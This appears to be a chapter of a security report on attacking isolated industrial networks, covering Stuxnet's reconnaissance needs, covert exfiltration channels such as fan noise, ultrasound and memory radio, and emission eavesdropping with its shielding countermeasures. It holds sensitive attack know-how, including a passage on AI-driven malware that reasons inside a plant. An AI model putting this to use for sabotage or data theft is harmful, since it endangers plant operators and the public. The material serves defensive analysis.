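Many facts about an isolated plant are public or nearly so. Manufacturers publish manuals, and procurement records show what a company bought. Langner points out that job advertisements show which control system a plant uses, and that an engineer who knows the system from one power plant can apply most of that knowledge at another. He would look for a plant's physical weak points in its hazard analyses, which are engineers' studies of what could go wrong.

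His own reconstruction of Natanz from television footage shows how much an outsider can learn from film. The footage showed control-room screens displaying the piping, the valves and the pressure in each stage. But after three years of research he still could not tell whether the plant used Siemens' standard monitoring software, since its screens might have been somewhere the cameras did not go. He was also somewhat uncertain about which parts in one picture were the exhaust valves. And he had Stuxnet's code to guide him, which the attackers did not have when they began.

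An attacker reasoning only from the original design would have missed those exhaust valves, and might well have tried to raise the gas pressure only for the valves to release it. A picture of the European installation from which the IR-1 cascades descend shows no valves, and Langner thinks Pakistan, whose network passed the design to Iran, may never have needed any to release excess pressure. He guesses that Iran designed this fine pressure control between 2003 and 2006 to cope with centrifuges that kept failing.

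Local changes like this are hard to deduce because someone made them in response to trouble at one site. Recent rewiring may not be documented yet. Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, adds that engineers share much of what they know without writing it down. She argues that obtaining this knowledge takes human spies, which is expensive and risky.

A controller can only enforce a pressure limit that it has stored, so Slayton's further claim that computers do not generally hold the detailed settings for controlling pressure in Iran's centrifuges goes too far. But the reasons people chose that limit, or what they do when a reading looks odd, may exist only in their heads.

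### Twenty unknown settings

A hypothetical plant shows how much such gaps can matter. Suppose an attack works only if the attacker knows twenty settings, each with two possible positions, which makes 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible configurations. If the attacker learns fifteen from documents, 2⁵, or 32, configurations remain, and a random guess has about a 3% chance of being right.

On a connected network this would be a minor inconvenience. An intruder who could check each setting separately would need five checks. One who learned only whether a whole attempt had worked would need at most 32 attempts, and about 16 on average. Behind an air gap the intruder may get only one attempt, and if all 32 possibilities are equally likely, no amount of skill raises the chance of choosing correctly above 1 in 32.

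In practice, though, a setting's possible values are rarely equally likely. If each of the five unknown settings has a 90% chance of being at the factory default, independently of the others, an attacker who assumes defaults has a 59% chance of getting all five right. Even with all twenty settings unknown, the chance of getting them all right is 12%, more than a hundred thousand times that of a blind guess.

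Intelligence does help here. An attacker who knew the industry well enough to guess each setting correctly 97% of the time would get all five right in 86% of cases, and all twenty in 54%. But plants tend to depart from the default where they have had problems, as Iran did with its exhaust valves, and the attack may depend on those settings.

Some settings may not affect the outcome. If only two of the five matter, a blind guess succeeds one time in four. How many matter depends largely on the attacker's aim. Langner observes that if the Stuxnet attackers had wanted catastrophic destruction, they could have left the valve attack running and waited. They would still have needed to know about the exhaust valves, but not when to stop the attack.

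### What the knowledge costs

Lindsay, a political scientist, argued from the case of Stuxnet in 2013 that the complexity of building such a weapon makes attack harder and defence more feasible than people generally appreciate. He thought this complexity slightly favours states that are already strong, whereas many people thought the internet gave weak attackers an advantage over them.

Lindsay and Kello debated this view in *A Cyber Disagreement* in 2014. Kello held that cyber weapons were expanding the range of possible harms between war and peace. Lindsay replied that the Bush administration had reportedly authorised $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme, a figure that excluded the expertise American and Israeli agencies already had. The money was for several projects, so it is not the cost of Stuxnet alone. Lindsay also pointed out that the attackers needed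 years of reconnaissance even though Iran's defences were poor, with default passwords and unpatched software.

Slayton's later cost-benefit analysis of Stuxnet, in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, reached a similar conclusion, that attackers lose much of their advantage when the target is physical infrastructure instead of an information network. Slayton thinks the operation probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and that intelligence gathering was the main expense. She also considers it relatively ineffective, and estimates that it delayed Iran's programme by under three months, far less than Langner's estimate of two years. But she adds that both sides perceived benefits far greater than their costs, so a determined attacker may still decide that such an operation is worthwhile.

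A more intelligent attacker might pay much less. According to Slayton, most of the cost was skilled labour, including the hackers who found software flaws and the nuclear engineers who understood enrichment. An attacker with plenty of cheap expertise would save most of that, but would still have to pay for spies.

Langner agrees that Stuxnet needed a state's resources but argues that similar attacks on other targets would not. Few places enrich uranium, whereas power stations, substations and chemical plants use standard control systems from a handful of suppliers in each industry, often in similar or identical configurations. He also thinks people who understand these systems are easy to recruit, because control engineers have comparatively low salaries and unpleasant shifts. Attackers can then accept a less reliable attack and use it against many targets. A power grid could collapse if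 several substations were disabled at once, though disabling one has little effect.

Green and colleagues doubt that knowledge transfers so easily. Two waterworks may do the same job, but they differ in size, equipment and age, so the attacker would have to study each one separately. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because an attacker's lack of knowledge protects a particular plant much better than it protects an industry. Suppose a standard attack fits one plant in eight. It will probably fail against a chosen plant, but if the attacker tries it on 40 plants, it should succeed at about five. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one success is over 99%. If all 40 plants are isolated, the attacker still needs a way into each, but an altered update from a common supplier could provide one.

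Stealing documents requires far less knowledge of the target than sabotaging equipment, because mistakes matter less. Copying a worthless file wastes some space on a drive, but closing the wrong valve may expose the malware. A 64-gigabyte USB stick can hold more than a million 50-kilobyte documents, so a few thousand worthless ones hardly matter. An analyst who has never seen the building can also usually understand a stolen report, but not an unlabelled number from a controller's memory.

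### Learning without a connection

Tests of AI hacking ability mostly measure performance with feedback. The UK's AI Security Institute tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Its ranges in 2026 include a corporate network and an industrial control system. An AI agent there can scan for machines, try a password, read the error message and try something else, as often as its budget allows. Success on a range is good evidence of how an agent would perform against networks like the one in Operation Highland, which the attackers could explore over existing connections. It is much weaker evidence of how an agent would perform against an isolated plant, because an air gap prevents this probing and retrying.

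A more relevant test would give the model the documents an outsider could obtain and let it submit a single program to run on a copy of the plant. The model would receive no feedback until the run was over. Comparing its scores on this test and on an ordinary cyber range would show how much of its success depends on feedback.

Attackers can still get some feedback from an isolated target. International inspectors reported how many centrifuges Iran was operating at Natanz, so the attackers could follow the results remotely, though slowly. More importantly, the attackers' code is inside the plant and can observe it directly. For example, Stuxnet accepted three ways of numbering the centrifuges, so the attackers did not have to know which one the plant used. Langner thinks the malware also monitored the centrifuges during the valve attack, most likely through their vibration sensors, to decide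 when to stop.

If the controller in the invented plant stores three of the five unknown settings, the code can read them on arrival, leaving only four possible configurations. Green and colleagues describe a real case from their waterworks, where only one analogue sensor was connected to the controller. An attacker who had taken over the controller could therefore identify the water level by seeing which part of the input memory changed. This would be much harder in a plant with hundreds of sensors, although some plants run a standard data service that spares an intruder from matching memory locations to devices.

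Conventional malware can respond only to situations its author anticipated. Malware that could make its own decisions, perhaps using a small AI model, might interpret labels its author had never seen, or infer from weeks of readings which valve affects which pressure. This would weaken the argument more than better planning from outside could, because the reasoning would take place inside the target, where the facts are available. But such malware would be harder to hide, because a capable model takes up gigabytes. It would also need a lot of computing power, which an old control-room computer may not have.

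Even then, the attacker could not learn some facts. The controller's program often leaves out mechanical parts, such as a check valve that lets water flow in only one direction. A controller also has no record of a sensor that sends its readings elsewhere on a separate wire. Watching a plant run normally does not show how it will behave under abnormal conditions, which is why Stuxnet's developers probably needed a test cascade. The code could experiment on the plant itself, but a failed experiment might shut the plant down and bring in investigators, as happened in Saudi Arabia.

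## Covert channels through sound, radio, heat, light and power

Malware on an isolated network can gather a lot of information about the machines around it, but it normally can't send any of it out until someone carries a drive out. A covert channel is a path not meant for communication that malware already inside a system uses to send or receive data, and it could remove this delay. For example, malware can vary the speed of a computer's fan so that a phone across the room picks up a message in the noise. *SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026) also requires that the transfer violate the system's security policy.

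A covert channel works only if malware is already running on the isolated machine to produce the signal and a receiver is close enough to detect it. Covert channels therefore don't help an attacker get into the machine. They differ from compromising emanations, which equipment gives off without any malware.

The receiver can be an ordinary phone or smartwatch, which an attacker can infect over the internet and wait for its owner to carry into the room. Some channels need a specialised radio or a sensor attached to a power line, which someone has to bring to the site. For an attacker with no other way to reach the site, the type of receiver may matter more than the speed of the channel.

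### How ordinary activity becomes a signal

To send data, malware needs to switch something between two states that a sensor can distinguish, one for 0 and the other for 1, and many parts of a computer can be used for this.

Speakers are the obvious way to send data as sound. In *SmartAttack*, Guri (2025) had a computer play a tone of 18.5 kilohertz for 0 and 19.5 kilohertz for 1. Most adults cannot hear tones that high, but a smartwatch's microphone can detect them. Guri works at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, where he and his colleagues have produced much of the research in this field.

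Many secure sites ban speakers to prevent leaks through sound, but their computers still have fans. Each passing blade pushes the air, so a fan with *n* blades turning *R* times a minute produces a tone of *nR*/60 hertz. A fan with seven blades produces about 117 hertz at 1,000 revolutions per minute and 187 hertz at 1,600. In *Fansmitter*, Guri, Solewicz and colleagues (2016) switched a processor's fan between two speeds and recorded the noise on a phone. The fan took time to change speed, so each bit took about four seconds at best.

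Guri (2024), in *PIXHELL Attack*, made a screen emit noise by displaying black and white stripes. White pixels draw more power than black ones, so the stripes vary the load on the screen's power supply. This makes coils and capacitors in the screen vibrate at a frequency that depends on the width of the stripes.

Changing electric currents also produce radio waves. *AirHopper* (Guri, Kedma and colleagues, 2014), an earlier experiment with striped images, used the cable between a computer and its monitor as an antenna, and a phone's FM radio received the signal. This works even when the monitor is off, because the graphics card keeps sending the image along the cable. *RAMBO* (Guri, 2024) used the electrical lines between the processor and the memory instead. In the simplest version, the malware writes to memory continuously for a 1 and pauses for a 0. The lines give off radio waves during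 the writes and much weaker ones during the pauses.

Heat is a much slower channel. In *BitWhisper*, Guri (2015) placed two computers side by side and ran one's processor hard until the other computer's temperature sensors registered a change. With the cases next to each other, the second computer took three minutes to warm by 1°C, the smallest change its sensors can register. Each additional centimetre between the cases added about 20 seconds.

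Malware can also send data through an indicator light. Choi and colleagues repeatedly disabled and enabled a USB mouse through Windows, which turned its light off and on where a camera or a person could see it. They used similar controls to start and stop charging a phone plugged into the computer, and an app on the phone read the message from the battery status.

A computer's power draw can also carry data through the building's wiring. *PowerHammer* (2018) describes malware that varies the processor's workload to change the current in the power lines. Choi and colleagues give its speed as 10 or 1,000 bits a second. The higher rate requires a sensor on the line that feeds the computer, while the lower one is possible from the building's main electrical panel.

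### The published measurements

The table gives the results of seven demonstrations.

| Demonstration | Medium | Distance | Bit rate | Receiver | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirHopper, 2014 | Radio from a display cable | 1–7 m, or 22 m with an unshielded cable | 104–480 bits a second | Infected phone with an FM radio | One phone model and four types of cable |
| BitWhisper, 2015 | Processor heat | Up to 40 cm | 1–8 bits an hour | Infected computer next to the sender | Two offices, with several arrangements of the computers |
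| Fansmitter, 2016 | Fan noise | 1–8 m | 900 bits an hour at 1 m, 600 at 4 m and 8 m | Infected phone | Computer laboratory with ordinary noise and air conditioning |
| RAMBO, 2024 | Radio from memory | 3–7 m | 1,000 bits a second at 3 m with 2–4% errors, 100 at 7 m with none | Specialised radio and antenna | Three desktop computers |
| PIXHELL, 2024 | Sound from a screen | 2 m | 5–20 bits a second | Phone or laptop | Four main screens, with a pattern that users could see unless the malware dimmed it |
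| SmartAttack, June 2025 | Ultrasound from speakers | More than 6 m | Up to 50 bits a second | Infected smartwatch | Three types of speaker, at 1–9 m |
| SPECTER, October 2026 | Phone charging, or a mouse light | Phone plugged into the computer, or line of sight to the mouse | 0.2–0.25 bits a second by charging, 1.0 by light | Phone, or a camera or observer | One Windows laptop and one Ubuntu desktop in a laboratory |

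RAMBO is the fastest of the seven, but it poorly suits a remote attacker because someone must bring a specialised radio within a few metres of the computer. AirHopper needs only a phone, but the phone in the experiment used its headphone cable as the antenna, and many newer phones have no FM radio or headphone socket. SmartAttack and PIXHELL need only a microphone, which every phone has.

Many of these figures come from very short messages. The recordings in the Fansmitter experiments show patterns of eight bits. In SmartAttack's tables, every partial error rate is close to a multiple of 1/24, which suggests that each test sent only 24 bits. An error rate of zero would then mean that 24 bits arrived intact, which is weak evidence that a long file would. With one type of speaker at 50 bits a second, the watch failed to receive the message at 8 metres but received it perfectly at 9. Guri suggests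 that echoes may explain some of these irregularities, and he considers 5 bits a second the most reliable rate.

Small changes in equipment or layout can also make a channel useless. Choi and colleagues sent data through three of five types of USB accessory on the Windows laptop, but through none of them on the Ubuntu desktop. They received a radio signal from the mouse cable only when the antenna touched it. When the two BitWhisper computers stood in the middle of a room, the second one took about 25 minutes to warm by one degree, because no wall or furniture kept the hot air near it.

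### How much a channel can carry

In 1948 the American mathematician Claude Shannon worked out the highest rate at which a noisy channel can carry data reliably:

**C = B log₂(1 + S/N)**

C is the capacity in bits per second, and B is the bandwidth, the width in hertz of the frequency range the signal occupies. S is the signal's power at the receiver, and N is the noise power in the same range. A good enough code can make errors as rare as the sender likes at any rate below C, but no code can do so above C. This simple form of the formula assumes random noise of equal strength across the band.

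Engineers usually give S/N in decibels, where each additional 10 decibels multiplies the ratio by 10. Guri measured 38 decibels for the RAMBO signal at half a metre and 8 decibels at 7 metres, which are ratios of about 6,300 and 6.3. The ratio fell by a factor of 1,000, but capacity depends on the ratio's logarithm, so capacity per hertz of bandwidth fell only from about 12.6 bits a second to 2.9.

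Whether a channel is fast enough depends on the size of the secret. These times assume that every bit arrives correctly and carries part of the file:

| Rate | 256-bit encryption key | One-megabyte document | One-terabyte file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits a second | About a quarter of a second | 2.2 hours | 254 years |
| 50 bits a second | 5 seconds | 1.9 days | 5,100 years |
| 1 bit a second | 4.3 minutes | 93 days | 254,000 years |
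| 8 bits an hour | 32 hours | 114 years | 114 million years |

At 1,000 bits a second, sending a terabyte (8 trillion bits) would take 8 billion seconds, or about 250 years. But even a heat channel could leak a cryptographic key over a weekend if both computers stayed in place.

*BeatCoin* (2018) examines the theft of private keys from cryptocurrency wallets that owners keep on isolated computers. Anyone who has such a key can spend the money from anywhere, so leaking 256 bits can be enough to steal all of it. A key that unlocks only files on the isolated network is worth much less to an outsider who can't reach those files.

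### What a cleverer attacker could improve

Better coding would help, because most of the demonstrations used simple methods. At 1,000 bits a second and 3 metres, at least 2% of RAMBO's bits arrived wrong. If the errors are independent, a 256-bit key has less than a 1% chance of arriving intact. Guri added a check bit to each block, which can reveal some errors but cannot correct them. An ideal code could correct a 2% error rate by giving up about 14% of the data rate, and sending the key would then take about 0.3 seconds.

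Ultrasound seems to have more room for improvement. Guri measured a signal-to-noise ratio of 15.1 decibels at 6 metres from a self-powered speaker sending 50 bits a second with two tones 1,000 hertz apart. If that ratio held across the 1,000 hertz between the tones, the capacity would be about 5,000 bits a second, a hundred times the rate he used. Sending a terabyte at that speed would still take about 50 years, and echoes and a moving wrist would probably keep a real attacker well below it.

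A limit for RAMBO is harder to calculate because Guri does not give the bandwidth for his signal-to-noise measurements. If an attacker could make RAMBO a hundred times faster too, sending a terabyte would take about two and a half years, and the receiver would have to stay within a few metres of the computer throughout.

More sophisticated malware could also search for whatever emitters the machine has, such as a speaker, a fan or a mouse with a light, and use several at once. Guri found that multiple screens could send different parts of a message on different frequencies. But a defender still gains a lot by removing the best emitters. Without speakers, an attacker might have to switch from ultrasound at 50 bits a second to a fan at 900 bits an hour, which is 200 times slower.

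A receiver can detect weaker signals by listening to each bit for longer, which averages out some of the noise. The RAMBO signal faded by 30 decibels between half a metre and 7 metres. If it kept fading at the same rate per tenfold increase in distance, at 70 metres it would be about 1.5% as strong as the noise, and the channel's capacity would be about 130 times lower than at 7 metres.

Guri received 100 bits a second without errors at 7 metres. An attacker who used the same share of the capacity at 70 metres would get about 0.75 bits a second, enough for a key in under six minutes or a one-megabyte document in four months. That distance is far beyond those he tested. Walls would weaken the signal further, and locking on to a signal so much weaker than the noise is difficult. But the capacity given by the formula never falls to zero, so a site protecting keys needs a much larger margin than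 one protecting large files.

Malware that understands what it reads could gain even more by sending summaries instead of whole documents. An uncompressed one-page summary of 3,000 characters is 24,000 bits, which would take under seven hours to send at 1 bit a second, while the documents it summarizes might take years. Shannon's formula limits the number of bits that get out but not their value, so intelligent malware could partly make up for a slow channel. Summarizing would not help an attacker who needs the whole of a large file, such as a database or the source code of a big program.

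Other limits are physical. Software cannot make a fan change speed faster than its motor allows or make a memory chip radiate more power than its circuits can produce. It also has little control over the noise at the receiver. An attacker could overcome some of these limits with a larger antenna or a closer receiver, but both require someone at the site.

Hiding the signal can make it weaker. PIXHELL's stripes are plainly visible at full brightness, so Guri dimmed them until the screen looked almost black. On three screens, the signal-to-noise ratio rose from 4–6 decibels at the darkest setting to 33–37 at the brightest. An attacker could use full brightness after everyone has gone home, but employees would have taken with them the phones that could receive the signal. Someone would have to leave a receiver in the room, or the attacker would have to infect a connected computer there that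 has a microphone.

### Sending commands in

An inward channel needs a sensor on the isolated machine and malware already reading that sensor. BitWhisper works in both directions because each computer can produce and measure heat. In one demonstration, a computer used heat to send a command that made its neighbour aim and fire a toy rocket launcher. Guri notes that employees at sites with isolated networks often have a separate computer for each network at the same desk, which would put an infected computer on the connected network within range of the isolated one.

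Commands can be very short. If malware arrives with 256 prepared instructions, an attacker can choose one with 8 bits, which BitWhisper could send in an hour at its highest rate. Malware that depends on a weekly USB drive might wait days for the same instruction. For a saboteur, choosing the moment of an attack could matter more than stealing files quickly.

Light can carry data over longer distances. *BeatCoin* mentions a 2017 experiment called aIR-Jumper, in which malware communicated with isolated networks from hundreds of metres away through security cameras and their infrared lights. The cameras can detect infrared light, which people cannot see. The attacker needs a line of sight to a camera and malware on the camera's network, so a site can block this route by keeping its cameras off the isolated network.

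None of these channels can infect a clean computer by itself. For example, a clean computer uses its temperature readings to control its fans and protect its parts. It does not run them as code, however an attacker varies the heat.

Some devices obey outside signals by design. Guri cites the DolphinAttack experiment, in which researchers gave voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa commands that people could not hear. A flaw in a Wi-Fi or Bluetooth chip can be worse, since it may let someone nearby run code on an uninfected machine. Both risks are good reasons to remove microphones and radios from isolated computers.

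### From the laboratory to the field

All seven demonstrations began with malware already in place, and the researchers knew which machine was sending, what kind of signal to look for and where to put the receiver. A real attacker would have to infect both an isolated computer and a suitable phone, and the phone would have to be close enough to the computer for long enough to receive the data. This is difficult but possible, and an attacker could improve the odds by infecting many employees' phones.

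There is still no confirmed case of an attacker using such a channel against an isolated network, and ESET found none in the 17 frameworks it compared. The best-known claim is badBIOS. In 2013 Dragos Ruiu, a Canadian security consultant, said malware had infected the BIOS, the built-in software that starts a computer, on several of his machines. He believed infected laptops without a network connection were exchanging data by ultrasound.

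Other specialists examined data that Ruiu released and found nothing malicious, and no confirmed sample of badBIOS has appeared. In the Fansmitter paper, Guri and colleagues say only that researchers "claimed to find" it.

The kind of link Ruiu described was feasible. *PowerHammer* cites an experiment from the same year in which two laptops 19 metres apart exchanged 20 bits a second by ultrasound, using their speakers and microphones. But this shows only that someone could have built such malware. Even in Ruiu's account, the sound connected machines that were already infected, and he suspected USB drives had spread the infection.

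The USB drives that known attackers relied on also carry far more data than these channels. A 64-gigabyte stick that leaves the building once a week averages about 850,000 bits a second, or 850 times RAMBO's highest rate. An attacker has more reason to use a covert channel when the malware arrived in a software update on a write-once disc, or when the site doesn't let drives leave.

Such a site can still make covert channels much harder to use by banning phones, watches and other personal electronics from the room, since these are the receivers a remote attacker is most likely to control. The ban has to cover visitors and cleaners as well as staff, because one infected phone is enough to collect a key. Distance and shielding can weaken any remaining signals.

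## Emission security: leaks from uninfected equipment, shielding and zoning

Distance and shielding also protect against compromising emanations, which uninfected equipment gives off during normal operation. An attacker only has to listen, so a site could check every drive and update perfectly and still lose secrets, with no malicious file to find afterwards. Preventing such attacks is called emission security, and the textbook chapter *Emission Security* takes its title from the term. The field is also called TEMPEST, originally a US code name.

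The listener does need a receiver near the equipment, so the main question for a remote attacker is who would put one there.

### The spikes at Bell Labs

The fullest official account of the discovery is NSA's *TEMPEST*, published in a secret in-house magazine in 1972. The agency released part of the article in 2007, according to Crypto Museum.

During the Second World War, the US Army and Navy encrypted teleprinter messages with a mixing device from Bell Telephone. In 1943, a researcher testing one at Bell Labs noticed that each time the machine advanced a step, a spike appeared on an oscilloscope (an instrument that displays voltages) in a distant part of the laboratory. When he studied the spikes, he found that he could read the message the machine was encrypting.

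The Army's Signal Corps doubted that anyone could do this in the field, so Bell's engineers moved into a building on Varick Street in New York, across the street from one of the Corps's cipher centres and about 80 feet (24 metres) away. They recorded signals for about an hour. Three or four hours later they had recovered about 75% of the text.

Within about six months, Bell Labs had suggested shielding the equipment, filtering the lines connected to it, and masking its signals with others. It built a shielded and filtered mixer, but the Signal Corps rejected it because enclosing the machine trapped heat, made maintenance extremely difficult and limited access to the controls. The Signal Corps instead told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet across. The problem was then largely forgotten until 1951, when the CIA read text from the same model at a point a quarter of a mile along its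 signal line.

New rules then required stations to control the area within 200 feet, run at least ten teleprinters at once to mask their signals, or obtain a waiver. The NSA calls the 200-foot figure "quite arbitrary". It was the largest zone that most stations could reasonably maintain.

In 1962 an officer inspecting such a zone in Japan found a hidden antenna under the eaves of a government-controlled hospital across the street, perhaps 100 feet from his cipher centre. It was gone by the next day, and nobody established what it had received. Whoever installed it had access to a nearby building, which a purely remote attacker would not have.

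### Reading a screen from its cable

The Dutch engineer Wim van Eck brought the problem to public attention in 1985 by using a modified television set to reconstruct a computer screen's picture from a distance. He replaced the television's line and frame timing circuits with oscillators he could adjust by hand.

His method works because a computer sends the whole picture to the screen many times a second, even when nothing changes. The signal travels pixel by pixel, and the cable acts as a weak antenna. A listener who knows how long each line and frame lasts can arrange the received signal into rows to reconstruct the picture.

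Flat screens also leak readable signals. Kuhn (2004), in *Electromagnetic Eavesdropping Risks of Flat-Panel Displays*, traced the signal from a laptop to the cable between its main circuit board and its screen. With an antenna 10 metres away, behind three plasterboard walls, he obtained easily readable text from 160 milliseconds of signal. Emissions from more than a hundred other computers running in the building did not mask the signal enough to prevent this.

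HDMI, a common digital connection for monitors, makes eavesdropping harder. It sends each colour along two wires with opposite voltages. Their emissions would cancel out if the voltages matched exactly, but small mismatches let some signal escape. HDMI also converts each 8-bit brightness value into a 10-bit code, so similar shades can produce very different signals, which makes the pictures from older eavesdropping programs blurred.

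Fernández, Martínez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep-TEMPEST*, trained a neural network to turn these signals back into screen images. Text-recognition software misread about 92% of the characters in images from an existing eavesdropping program. A network trained on real recordings cut the error rate to 35%, and one trained first on simulated signals and then on real ones cut it to just under 30%.

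Readers can guess many of the missing letters in an ordinary sentence, but not in a random password. If each character has an independent 30% chance of being wrong, an eavesdropper would recover a 12-character password from the screen without errors only about 1.4% of the time.

The experiment tested image reconstruction, not range, and the antenna was fairly close to the cable. In one example, at a screen resolution the network had not trained on, it got half the characters wrong. An attacker could prepare for this by training a network for each likely resolution. Simulated training signals are very easy to make, but a network trained only on them got about half the characters in real recordings wrong. The attacker could supplement them with real recordings from a similar monitor elsewhere, without approaching the target.

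### What cleverer listening has gained

DisplayPort, a newer connection, scrambles pixel data, so pictures from older eavesdropping methods look like random noise. To get round this, Erdeljan built a copy of the scrambler in software and synchronised it with the target for his 2023 doctoral thesis, *Eavesdropping risks of the DisplayPort video interface*. He recovered clearly readable text from 8 metres, using a receiver that captured far less than the full signal. Erdeljan and Kuhn (2026) published the work in a journal as *Electromagnetic eavesdropping on DisplayPort*, with recordings from 5 and 8 metres.

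This kind of scrambling has no secret key, so anyone who works out the timing can undo it. Encrypting the video link would be much stronger. Kuhn argued that even a weak key exchange would probably defeat an eavesdropper who receives only a noisy copy of it.

Using more of the signal also improves eavesdropping. In *Benefits of Coherent Demodulation for Eavesdropping on HDMI Emissions*, Erdeljan and Kuhn (2024) point out that earlier demonstrations usually measured a signal's strength and discarded its phase (the wave's position in its cycle). When Fernández and colleagues withheld the phase from their network, its error rate rose from 35% to nearly 44%. In *Multiband Pixel Colour Classification from HDMI Emissions*, Erdeljan and Kuhn (2025) kept the phase and combined several frequency bands, which made some text more readable from 12 metres.

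Public documents can also help an attacker. *Coordinated Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks for Voter--Ballot Linking* (2026) tested a mock-up of the display in a Brazilian voting machine. The antenna was about 45 centimetres away, behind a masonry wall, and the screen resolution came from official specifications. The test recovered the number "91" from the screen in real time. In a similar experiment, *Pre-Characterization of Electromagnetic Side-Channel Leakage Using Publicly Available Information* (2026) used an ordinary television antenna in the next room.

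Greater distances are possible. Fernández and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which De Meulemeester, Scheers and Vandenbosch read a high-definition display from 80 metres away. But in all of these tests, someone had placed an antenna nearby.

### What 60 decibels of shielding achieves

A shielded room is a metal enclosure that reflects and absorbs radio waves. Engineers measure its effect in decibels. If a shield reduces a signal's power by a factor F, its attenuation is

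**10 log₁₀ F decibels.**

Sixty decibels of shielding cuts a signal's power by a factor of a million. In free space, radio power falls with the square of the distance, so the shielding has the same effect as moving the listener a thousand times further away. Someone who could read an unshielded screen from 100 metres would have to come within 10 centimetres.

A listener can recover some of this loss by averaging repeated images of a still screen. Because the picture stays the same while the noise varies randomly, adding N repeats multiplies the picture's power by N² but the noise power by only N. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore improves by a factor of N, or 10 log₁₀ N decibels. A screen that refreshes 60 times a second produces 6,000 repeats in 100 seconds, for a gain of about 38 decibels.

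Even after averaging 6,000 images, a listener is 22 decibels worse off with the shield than with a single image and no shield. If that single image had been readable from 100 metres, the listener would now have to be within about 8 metres.

| Shielding | Reduction in power | Same effect as multiplying distance by | Time a screen must stay still for averaging to cancel the shielding |
|---|---|---|---|
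| 20 dB | 100 times | 10 | 1.7 seconds |
| 40 dB | 10,000 times | 100 | 2.8 minutes |
| 60 dB | 1 million times | 1,000 | 4.6 hours |
| 80 dB | 100 million times | 10,000 | 19 days |
| 100 dB | 10 billion times | 100,000 | 5.3 years |

Better signal processing can bring a listener closer to these times. Kuhn explains in *Security Limits for Compromising Emanations* that the clocks in graphics cards drift within seconds, which limits an eavesdropper who matches the frame rate by hand to fewer than 1,000 repeats. A computer can instead record the signal and work out the exact frame rate afterwards, so the number of repeats depends on memory and processing power.

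However, a skilled eavesdropper still cannot make the screen stay still for longer, and averaging does little for an event that happens only once, such as a keystroke or a page that someone scrolls past. Even a perfect receiver would pick up background noise and thermal noise from its own antenna. The receiver in Kuhn's example adds 10 decibels of noise, so a perfect one would gain at most 10 decibels.

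Kuhn calculated in 2005 that a room with 60 decibels of shielding should adequately protect ordinary office equipment against radio eavesdropping from 30 metres. He assumed that the attacker would average only 32 images, because it is hard to aim an antenna or match a frame rate before any picture is visible. Averaging 6,000 images would gain the attacker another 23 decibels. This exceeds Kuhn's margin of about 10 decibels below readable text, so on his other assumptions the text would become readable from more than 100 metres.

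Those other assumptions favour the attacker. They include a quiet rural site, an array of six antennas and equipment that radiates as much as civilian rules allow. In the demonstrations where Kuhn obtained clearly readable results, the equipment radiated at least 2,000 times less than that, which would bring the distance back to a few metres. A 60-decibel room is therefore probably adequate for a site that controls the surrounding land, but less adequate for a site with strangers on the other side of the wall.

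The NSA's specification for shielded enclosures calls for 100 decibels of attenuation. Kuhn shows that a site needs 40 of those decibels to protect against a listener 30 centimetres away instead of 30 metres.

### Doors, cables and repairs

The largest leak in a shielded room limits how well the room works. A room with 100 decibels of shielding lets out one ten-billionth of the power inside. If a worn door seal lets out one millionth, the room provides only about 60 decibels.

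Doors are a common weak point because they have to make continuous electrical contact with the frame every time they close. They usually do this through rows of metal springs, which bend, wear and collect dirt. A door propped open provides very little shielding.

A metal cable that passes through the wall without a filter can pick up signals inside and radiate them outside. Optical fibre avoids this if it contains no metal and passes through a suitably narrow metal tube. Air vents need metal honeycomb, which lets air through but blocks radio waves up to a certain frequency.

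Maintenance can undo this work, for instance when an electrician drills a hole for a new cable. A room can lose most of its protection without looking any different, so a site has to measure the shielding again after building work, and also periodically. Repairs to the equipment may matter too. *Keystroke Detection by Exploiting Unintended RF Emission from Repaired USB Keyboards* (2025) studies keyboards that, after a repair, give off radio emissions that reveal what people type.

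Some sites shield individual computers instead. This costs less than shielding a whole room if there are only a few machines, but it brings back the wartime problems of heat and access. A technician who leaves out a screw or a gasket when closing the case may also leave a gap in the shielding.

### Filters and separate lines

Signals can travel farther along wires and pipes than through the air. NSA describes emanations that traveled half a mile or more as radio waves, and others that followed power lines, telephone lines or water pipes for over a mile. Filters on the power and signal lines worked fairly well against the leak the CIA found in 1951, but did not reduce radiation through the air.

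A power filter lets through the mains current, which alternates 50 or 60 times a second, and blocks much faster signals. It is less effective against slow changes in a machine's power draw. The NSA found that the voltage on the power lines of its rotor cipher machines varied with the number of rotors moving, which could reveal details of the encryption.

Encryption does not protect a message that leaks onto a neighbouring wire before it is encrypted. Kuhn (2005), in slides for a talk on emission limits, cites an example from the memoirs of Peter Wright, a former MI5 officer. In 1960 British intelligence found faint traces of unencrypted messages on the cable that carried the French embassy's encrypted telex traffic out of the building.

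Military and diplomatic sites in NATO countries practise red/black separation to prevent emission leaks. Red equipment and cables carry secrets in readable form, while black equipment and cables carry encrypted or unclassified data. Engineers keep the two physically apart, often with separate power supplies, and connect them only through encryption devices or other controlled points. Later running a telephone cable beside a red one can defeat the separation.

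### Zones and secret limits

A site with plenty of land can rely on distance for protection. NATO sorts equipment into three levels by how close a listener could get. According to public descriptions, that distance is about 1 metre for Level A, 20 metres for Level B and 100 metres for Level C. In free space, a signal weakens by 40 decibels between 1 metre and 100 metres, so Level C equipment can radiate about 10,000 times as much power as Level A equipment for the same protection. The United States has three similar levels.

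The emission limits were still secret when Kuhn wrote in 2005. Freedom-of-information requests had produced only some terminology and well-known test methods. Outsiders therefore could not check how much averaging the standards assumed an attacker could do. Kuhn's example shows that this assumption can change the safe distance severalfold.

Secrecy also raises the cost. Only a few cleared defence contractors could make equipment to the secret standards, and governments controlled its export, so few civilian organisations used it. Keeping attackers at a distance can be expensive too, because controlling 100 metres in every direction takes about 3 hectares of land, which a rural base may already own but a city office could hardly buy.

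Changes to what the screen displays are cheaper. Kuhn found that filling the less important bits of each pixel's colour with random values hid the text from his receiver. Averaging cannot remove this noise, because the noise repeats each time the screen redraws the picture. Fernández and colleagues made most of the text illegible to their neural network by adding noise too faint for users to notice.

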